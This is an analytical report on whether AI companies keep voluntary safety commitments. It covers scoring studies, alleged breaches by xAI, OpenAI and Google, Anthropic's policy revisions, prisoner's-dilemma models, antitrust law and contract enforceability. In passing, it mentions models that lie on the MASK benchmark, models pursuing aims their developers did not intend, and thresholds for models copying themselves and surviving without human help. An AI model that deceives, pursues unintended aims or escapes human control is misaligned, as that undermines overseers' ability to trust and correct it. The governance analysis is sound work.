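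The most important weakness for enforcement is in how companies define acceptable risk. Every company scored below 25% on setting a limit that outsiders could check. Words such as "severe" and "acceptable" rarely came with a measurable condition. Companies did better at describing how they would decide whether to proceed with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Outsiders can therefore often learn how a company will decide, but not what result would require it to stop.

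xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts, or government agencies, unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations, and this became "may notify". Stelling and colleagues list only the losses. For the same revision, Zhu counted 17 weakenings, ten strengthenings and seven additions, so the overall direction was downward but the picture was more mixed.

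Stelling and colleagues note that a company might drop a promise because it was badly designed, or simplify its public document while improving its internal practice. Unless the company explains the change, outsiders struggle to tell these cases from an ordinary retreat.

### Did companies keep their White House promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at companies' conduct instead of their policy documents. They covered the seven companies that made the July 2023 commitments and nine that joined later. They drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the eight commitments, such as whether a company runs outside red-teaming or has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored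 all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it was the last to sign, in July 2024, so it had less than six months to produce evidence.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

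Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the average in the abstract is 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes are consistent only with the lower figure.) Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. This is more surprising than the security score, because a company has good reasons to keep its defences secret, but a reward scheme is of little use if nobody knows about it.

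A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that they found a breach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private. The researchers were also sometimes generous. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

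The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies that sell models would do this anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report on their progress after six months and explain what they did differently because of the commitment.

### Promises missed while still in force

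A few small groups that read company documents closely found most of the documented breaches. One is the Midas Project, a nonprofit whose Watchtower site records changes to AI companies' policies and alleged violations of them. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the Midas Project noticed Anthropic had deleted several of its White House commitments from its website. Deleting a promise from a website makes it harder to find but doesn't by itself withdraw it. The Midas Project decides for itself what counts as a violation, so the companies' replies deserve attention too.

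The promise made in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025 is the simplest to check. Several companies met the deadline at the last moment. Writing from the summit, Wildeford listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. But The Midas Project (2025) concluded later that month that most of the sixteen original signatories had not met all of the promise's components. This was a strict test, which Meta failed despite having published a framework.

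Other signatories published no framework. Stelling and colleagues name six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight out of twenty, including all three Chinese signatories. Samsung probably explains part of the difference. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists it as a signatory, but it is not among the six or the twelve companies with frameworks.

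xAI published a draft in February 2025, which according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months late. In between, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports its safety tests. Stelling and colleagues treat this as a broken promise, because xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The framework was still a draft at the time, which gives xAI some excuse. They add that Grok 4 exceeded thresholds for cyber capability in that draft, and that xAI left the thresholds out of the August version.

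xAI then provided the clearest breach on record. xAI (2025) dated its new framework 20 August. In it, the company made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, the benchmark for lying. Within about a week it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% according to xAI's own model card. The watchdog AI Lab Watch drew attention to the figure in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported it more widely.

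xAI had addressed the result in the model card without acknowledging a violation. It argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas. It also wrote that it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so the MASK results did not "currently pose serious concerns". AI Lab Watch later noted that xAI had not replied to its criticism.

The company's explanation might justify a different rule for coding models, but the rule it had just published made no exception for them. The explanation is also weaker than it looks, because a coding agent can act on a computer as well as talk, and xAI acknowledges in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that this creates extra risks of misuse. But the breach may have added little danger, since AI Lab Watch considers MASK almost irrelevant to catastrophic misalignment. The breach was easy to prove because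 xAI had committed to a number. A later release, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit, before xAI dropped the number in June 2026.

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex involved a less precise promise. OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026 and classified it as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads the framework as requiring that a model with this classification have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

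OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and it did not believe that this model could. But it acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the text was not ambiguous. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the safeguards depended on an ability that the company could not reliably measure, and no outside body had the authority to settle the matter before the release.

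Google's case concerns missing documentation for a model update. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

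A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this model all along. If so, Google's first reply was wrong, and people used a new frontier model for seven days while the company pointed to tests of the old one. That wouldn't prove a breach, because Google may well have run the evaluations it promised, and Stelling and colleagues found no commitment in its framework to publish the results. Without published results, outsiders can't check whether Google ran the evaluations.

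### Promises kept at a cost

Good evidence of promises that companies kept is harder to find. A company that tests a model on schedule rarely makes news, and keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that it would keep a difficult one. The informative cases are those in which the company had something to lose by keeping its promise.

OpenAI's training pauses in August 2026 are probably the best example of a company keeping a commitment under a safety framework. OpenAI paused when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold, before anyone had shown that the model had crossed it. Whether or not the framework required a full halt, delaying training puts a company at a disadvantage in a close race.

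In February 2026, Anthropic kept its limits on military use of its model under heavy pressure, in the same week that it removed the promise to pause from its safety framework. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to allow the US military unrestricted use of the model or face penalties. Anthropic reportedly offered to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon, but it would not allow the military to use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. These limits concerned what a customer could do with the model and did not come from the safety framework.

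Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, after employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. Wildeford argues that the company was already moving away from this promise by 2021, when it took on a $1.2 billion contract with Israel. Google withdrew the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

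## Why companies loosen their commitments, and the case for letting them

A company can make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to drop it later. Economists call this time inconsistency. One example in Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) is about houses on a flood plain. A government that doesn't want people to build there announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people believe the announcement, nobody builds and the government has nothing to pay for. But if houses go up, protecting them becomes the better choice, and the government builds the defences after all. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build.

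Safety commitments can fail in the same way. A company that promises to hold back dangerous models immediately gains trust from recruits, customers and regulators. Keeping the promise means giving up sales and a lead later, when the company has such a model and a rival is about to release one. By then the recruits have joined, and breaking the promise mainly makes the company's next one less credible. If the company values that credibility less than the sales and the lead, it drops the promise. Outsiders can foresee this, so a company that wants to be believed may be better off if somebody can punish it for breaking its promise.

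The government in the example learns nothing new between making its announcement and building the defences. A company has a stronger case for revising its policy if it does so because experience has shown that the policy was bad. Much of the argument over version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which withdrew the company's promise to pause, is about which of these two cases it resembles.

### A game with two companies

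Competition makes promises harder to keep. Suppose two companies have each promised to hold back dangerous models, and each must decide whether to keep or drop its promise without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one company's payoffs, in arbitrary units that cover everything it cares about, including profit and safety. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
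|---|---|---|
| Company keeps | 3 | 0 |
| Company drops | 4 | 1 |

If the rival keeps its promise, the company gets 4 by dropping its own promise and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops its promise, the company gets 1 by dropping and 0 by keeping. Dropping is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so it is the dominant strategy. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have had by keeping their promises. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the leading AI companies.

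If a court or regulator imposes a penalty, *p*, on any company that drops its promise, dropping is worth 4 − *p* when the rival keeps its promise and 1 − *p* when the rival drops it. Keeping is still worth 3 and 0, so it is better in both cases if *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, for example, both companies keep their promises and get 3 each, so neither is penalized.

The penalty works this well only if both companies face it. If only one does, that company keeps its promise and gets 0, while its rival drops its promise and gets 4. Without the penalty, the first company would have dropped its promise too and got 1, so accepting the penalty alone leaves it worse off.

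Trust can replace a penalty if a company gains less from being the only one to drop its commitment. If the 4 in the table becomes 2 and the other numbers stay the same, keeping the commitment is the better response to a rival that keeps (3 against 2), though dropping it is still the better response to a rival that drops (1 against 0). The lower figure might describe a company that takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, or one whose customers would leave if it dropped its commitment. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

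If the company thinks its rival will keep its promise with probability *q*, keeping its own is worth 3*q* on average and dropping it is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*. Keeping is better when *q* is above one half, so the company does better to keep its promise if it thinks its rival probably will too. A credible inspection of the rival could therefore raise the company's confidence enough to change the outcome, without any fines. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspection would achieve nothing, because a company does better by dropping its promise even when it is certain that its rival will keep its own.

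It's hard to tell from AI companies' statements whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Companies would face that pressure in either game. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. Felstead (2026) quotes this in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* as a notable offer from a market leader. A company in an assurance game would make such an offer, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to make it too, since it gains if its rival believes it and holds back.

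### Anthropic's argument for version 3.0

In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues against binding itself when competitors are not bound. Its earlier policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. One of its executives told TIME, in a remark Semafor repeated, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

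In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic also described what had gone wrong with the old policy. It had hoped that it would be clear when a model crossed a capability threshold, and that this could persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity", where its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time one finishes.

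Meanwhile, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the highest safeguards looked unattainable for a single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and says it will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

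Some of these problems became clear only with experience, particularly the ambiguity of the tests, but others were foreseeable. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that it recognised when writing the original policy that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would be helping by then. It also already had competitors in 2023. To that extent, the company withdrew its promise because a burden it had expected was getting closer, the pattern Kydland and Prescott described.

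There is also some tension between this argument and Anthropic's reason for existing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company leads its rivals to behave more responsibly. Amodei writes there that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, a company that keeps its promise alone gets more than the 0 in the table. Both positions can hold if the effect is strong enough to spread an easy practice, such as publishing risk assessments, but too weak to make up for a long pause.

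Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real. They see three courses that were open to Anthropic. It could pause as promised and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would give it a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they prefer. But they also suggest less demanding, unconditional promises that Anthropic could have made, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. They add that a company that blames collective action should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation that covers everyone. Amodei went some way towards this in November 2026, when he outlined federal legislation that would include limits on the pace of development.

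### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced part of what it withdrew with three promises that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Condition | Promise |
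|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
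| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The promise to match careful competitors fits the assurance game well, since Anthropic promises to keep its commitments if the others keep theirs. But it requires all the relevant competitors to be careful. If Anthropic is level with three cautious companies and one reckless one, neither of its promises to delay applies, because it has no lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic expects the least careful developer to set the pace in this situation.

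The conditions are also very hard to verify. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition holds and will have to use its best judgement. It would need to know what its rivals had trained but not released, and how well their safeguards worked. Outsiders would know even less. They could show that Anthropic had broken its promise to delay while in the lead only if they knew what evidence the company had about its rivals and what it believed about its own position.

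This uncertainty matters more under the new policy because the default has changed. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had none. It now starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. When nobody can establish the facts about competitors, Anthropic is now left with the weaker safeguards rather than the stronger ones it would have kept before.

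In September 2026, Amodei proposed a partial remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called on every frontier company to admit outside evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, to check whether it followed its safety practices and commitments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called admitting them the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of development. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for other companies, and had begun working with evaluators by November.

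An evaluator inside Anthropic can check what Anthropic does, but some of the company's promises depend on what happens inside its competitors. To check whether the conditions of those promises are met, evaluators would have to work at all the leading developers and be free to share their conclusions. Amodei wants governments to require developers to give evaluators this access.

### The critics and the replies

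People relied on the earlier promise when deciding where to work and whom to support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gathered many of their complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April 2026. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted them. Hubinger has since said that he was describing what the conditions were and did not mean that they would never change.

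AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider firm regulation. If a promise helped delay a law, the company should at least keep it.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, gave the fullest reply. He accepts that the original text and many employees' statements presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be, that this reflected poor judgement, and that the policy played some role in recruitment. But he rejects the charge that the commitments held back regulation, because he understood them as a trial run for laws. The evidence that people relied on the promise is strong, since even an employee who defends the new policy concedes much of it. The claim about regulation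 is much less certain. California, New York and the EU have since required companies to publish frameworks much like the voluntary ones.

Critics also argue that a commitment never constrained a company that could drop it as soon as it became burdensome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for two decades, says that every AI company he can recall has gone back on such promises "as soon as the bill comes due". Habryka set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the odds had fallen to about zero.

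This criticism doesn't fit the whole policy. Anthropic says it built increasingly accurate filters for chemical and biological weapons content to meet its ASL-3 standard, at a cost it considered reasonable. By the company's own account, the policy changed its conduct when compliance was affordable. But the promise to pause was meant for cases where complying would be very expensive, and there the critics have a good argument.

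Anthropic's defenders reply that the early thresholds were guesses, and the company's changelog supports this. In 2023, Anthropic planned stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, it concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require those safeguards. It has redefined its threshold for automated research three times in 2026 alone and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Thomas says that setting precise thresholds years in advance was extremely hard.

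Rigid rules can also misdirect effort. If a policy demands near-perfect protection against the theft of model weights, a company may pull engineers away from a measure that takes less work and would reduce risk more. Rigid rules can distort judgement too. Williams and Freund report the company's concern that reaching a threshold would trigger costly safeguards or a pause, which gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached one.

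These are good reasons to revise thresholds and leave the choice of safeguards open, but weaker reasons to give up the duty to stop. Anthropic could have kept a promise to hold back any model for which it lacked a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, without specifying the tests or safeguards in advance. It recommends roughly that standard for the whole industry but won't adopt it alone because of competition. The defence of version 3.0 therefore depends much more on the collective action argument than on the problems with rigid rules.

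The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change before it had a model that would have triggered a pause. Both still want Anthropic to lose trust over the change. Mowshowitz's reason is that only public anger at a broken promise enforced the policy. In the game, that anger is the penalty, and it was too small to outweigh the loss Anthropic expected from a pause. The penalty will shrink further if people excuse every well-explained retreat.

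### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he attributed the delay to a higher standard for security and alignment. No incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

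Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, so the delay supports the view that a company can act carefully without a binding promise. It also shows that Anthropic will accept some competitive disadvantage on its own, which weakens the claim that slowing down alone is pointless. Mowshowitz had written in April that he would admit he was wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Whether the six-week delay meets that standard depends on how one measures it.

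Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how much Anthropic's delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continued. The estimate doesn't measure the cost to Anthropic or the benefit of protecting the next model's weights better. A delay can be expensive for the company and worthwhile for its security, yet give the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare.

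Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait would recur with each new model, so the delays could add up. Lifland estimates that following the rule throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent.

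In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would gain much less time than that, even with the 60-day wait he wants the law to require, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

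These estimates don't refute the collective action argument. Even if one company can afford to hold back, doing so gains little time. Anthropic's delay runs until January, so nobody can yet say whether rivals will use it to overtake the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had already told Fortune (2026) in September, after earlier slowdowns, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

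### Joint promises and antitrust law

Companies could gain assurance about each other by making an agreement, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a court could treat a joint pause as per se illegal, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

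A safety motive might not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't their customers. Their lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general.

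The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a pact, although one company's failed test would still hold up another's product. The central difficulty Felstead identifies is that notification, verification and consequences for defecting would make a pause credible but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

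The Seoul commitments are probably safer because each company sets its own thresholds and decides alone whether a model has crossed them. For the same reason, a company can learn very little from them about what its rivals will do.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI progress. They sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies reached the agreement largely in public, on 12 September. Amodei published his first essay on pacing that day, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favourably. The plaintiffs say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

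Public expressions of support are weak evidence of an agreement, and Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would need government support. Still, the lawsuit poses a problem for promises that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic publishes a promise to match careful rivals and a rival publishes the same promise, a plaintiff could describe the two texts as an offer and an acceptance. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, notes that the plaintiffs don't object to companies that slow down individually. But a company that does so gets a payoff of 0 in the game if its rivals carry on.

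Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that request safety regulation and antitrust exemptions together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the bid a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

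The prisoner's dilemma helps to explain this suspicion, because companies that agree to keep prices high face the same payoffs as the two AI companies. Both gain if both keep the agreement, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Antitrust law deliberately stops companies from escaping that dilemma, because customers benefit when the companies fail to cooperate. The payoffs in the table measure only what the companies want, so someone outside the companies has to judge whether a joint pause would protect the public or just the companies' profits.

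There are options short of an exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether such work fits within existing law or regulators need to give clearer guidance. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could provide that guidance, since they are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. Felstead wants the new version to explain when a court should weigh a pausing arrangement under the rule of reason.

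Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. A large enough penalty would also make keeping the promise the better choice for each company, whatever it expected its rivals to do. He considers this the least likely option in the near term.

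## Contracts, charters and trusts as ways to bind a company

A legislature would have to pass Felstead's statute, but a company that wants people to believe its promises can bind itself by giving someone else a say over them. It can sign a contract, which it cannot change alone, or write the promise into its charter, the founding document that sets out who controls the company. A published safety framework is usually neither a contract nor part of the charter.

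### Why a published policy is usually not a contract

Suppose a hospital group is choosing between two AI suppliers. One promises in its safety framework not to release a model unless its safeguards keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. The other has no framework and costs $300,000 a year less. The hospital group picks the first because of the framework and spends $2 million building its records system around the supplier's model. A year later, the supplier publishes a new version of the framework without the promise and releases a model that the old version would not have allowed. The hospital group asks a court to enforce the original framework.

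A customer must first show that the supplier promised it something. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, an offer invites someone to conclude a bargain by accepting. A public announcement can be an offer if it is specific enough. In *Lefkowitz v. Great Minneapolis Surplus Store* (1957), a shop advertised a fur stole worth $139.50 for $1, first come, first served. The Minnesota Supreme Court held the shop to its offer because the advertisement left nothing to negotiate.

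Companies address their safety frameworks to the public and don't tell readers how to accept them. Courts are likely to treat these frameworks as a federal court treated a privacy policy in *In re Northwest Airlines Corp. Privacy Litigation* (2004). Northwest had given passenger records to NASA despite the policy on its website. The court dismissed the passengers' contract claim because "general statements of policy are not contractual".

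A contract also needs consideration, meaning each side gives something in exchange for what the other gives. The hospital paid for access to a model, not for the framework, which the supplier would have published even if the hospital had bought elsewhere. The two could have made the framework part of the bargain by writing it into the sales contract. Otherwise, the hospital will probably face an "entire agreement" clause, a standard term by which both sides accept that promises made outside the contract don't count.

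Even a policy that becomes part of a contract may not last. In 1986, the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other posts if theirs disappeared, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It withdrew the policy in 1992. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer could end such a policy even if the condition it had named never occurred. The policy had to have no fixed duration and to have run for a reasonable time, and the employer had to give reasonable notice and take away no vested benefits. Pacific Bell's promise was much like an if-then commitment, and the company had made it to identifiable people who worked in return.

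AI companies are much more open about reserving the right to revise their policies. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" that it will continually update. Lawyers call a promise illusory if the party making it may drop it at will, and an illusory promise is not legally binding.

### Reliance and third-party claims

People who relied on a promise without a contract can try promissory estoppel. Section 90 of the Restatement makes a promise binding if the person who made it should have expected others to rely on it, somebody did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The hospital relied on the framework, and the supplier probably hoped customers would.

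The promise must also be clear. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a Yahoo executive assured a woman by phone that the company would deal with fake profiles her former boyfriend had posted. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that federal law protecting websites did not bar her from suing over that assurance. But it added that a general policy of monitoring content would not have been enough, and that Yahoo could avoid liability by disclaiming any intention to be bound.

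The hospital can point only to the supplier's general policy. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" is not very clear, and the supplier can argue that nobody should rely on a document it had said it would revise. The hospital would have a much better case if a sales manager had promised in writing that the supplier would not release a particular kind of model while the hospital was a customer.

Winning in court would not restore the promise either. Courts may limit the remedy "as justice requires", and they often award only what the claimant lost by relying on the promise. In *Kajima/Ray Wilson v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2000), a builder that should have won a public contract could recover the cost of preparing its bid but not its lost profit. The hospital still has a working model, so it has not wasted most of its $2 million. Its clearest loss is the extra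 $300,000 it paid for a year of the more expensive supplier. That sum would be unlikely to deter a developer that expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from a release.

The hospital could instead claim to be a third-party beneficiary, meaning an outsider who may sue on a contract because its parties intended the outsider to benefit. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let an employee sue the payroll company her employer had hired. The court held that an outsider can sue only if benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the contract, not just a likely effect, and if letting them sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

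The hospital would have to find such a contract. The Seoul pledge is unlikely to qualify, for much the same reasons a framework doesn't. If the supplier had promised its cloud provider that it would follow its framework, the hospital might be able to sue on that promise, but the provider probably wanted the promise to protect its own business.

Courts also read these promises narrowly. Wal-Mart's contracts required its foreign suppliers to meet labour standards and allowed Wal-Mart to inspect them. When the suppliers' workers sued, the Ninth Circuit held in *Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009) that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not promised to do so. Third parties may also be unable to enforce a company's contract with the government. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a dispute about drug prices, the Supreme Court did not let a county that ran clinics enforce agreements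 in which manufacturers had only accepted duties already set by statute.

The supplier and the cloud provider could solve this problem by naming the hospital in their contract and giving it the right to sue. But under the Restatement, they could generally still change the contract until the hospital relied on it, sued to enforce it or agreed to it at their request.

### What a binding contract would need

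The hospital would do better to negotiate the promise into its own contract. For example, the supplier could agree not to release a model until a named evaluator certifies that experts spent 200 hours attacking its safeguards and failed to extract any item on an agreed list of dangerous information. If the supplier releases the model anyway, it refunds a year's fees, and the hospital may end the contract without charge or ask a court to stop the release. The hospital, the supplier and the evaluator must all sign any change to the clause.

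This clause has much of what a framework lacks. A court can compare what the supplier did with the agreed test, and the hospital can rely on the evaluator's certificate instead of the supplier's word for the result. Because the refund is fixed, the hospital doesn't have to prove its loss. The supplier can't escape the promise by publishing a new version, but the three signatories can replace the test if it turns out to be a bad one.

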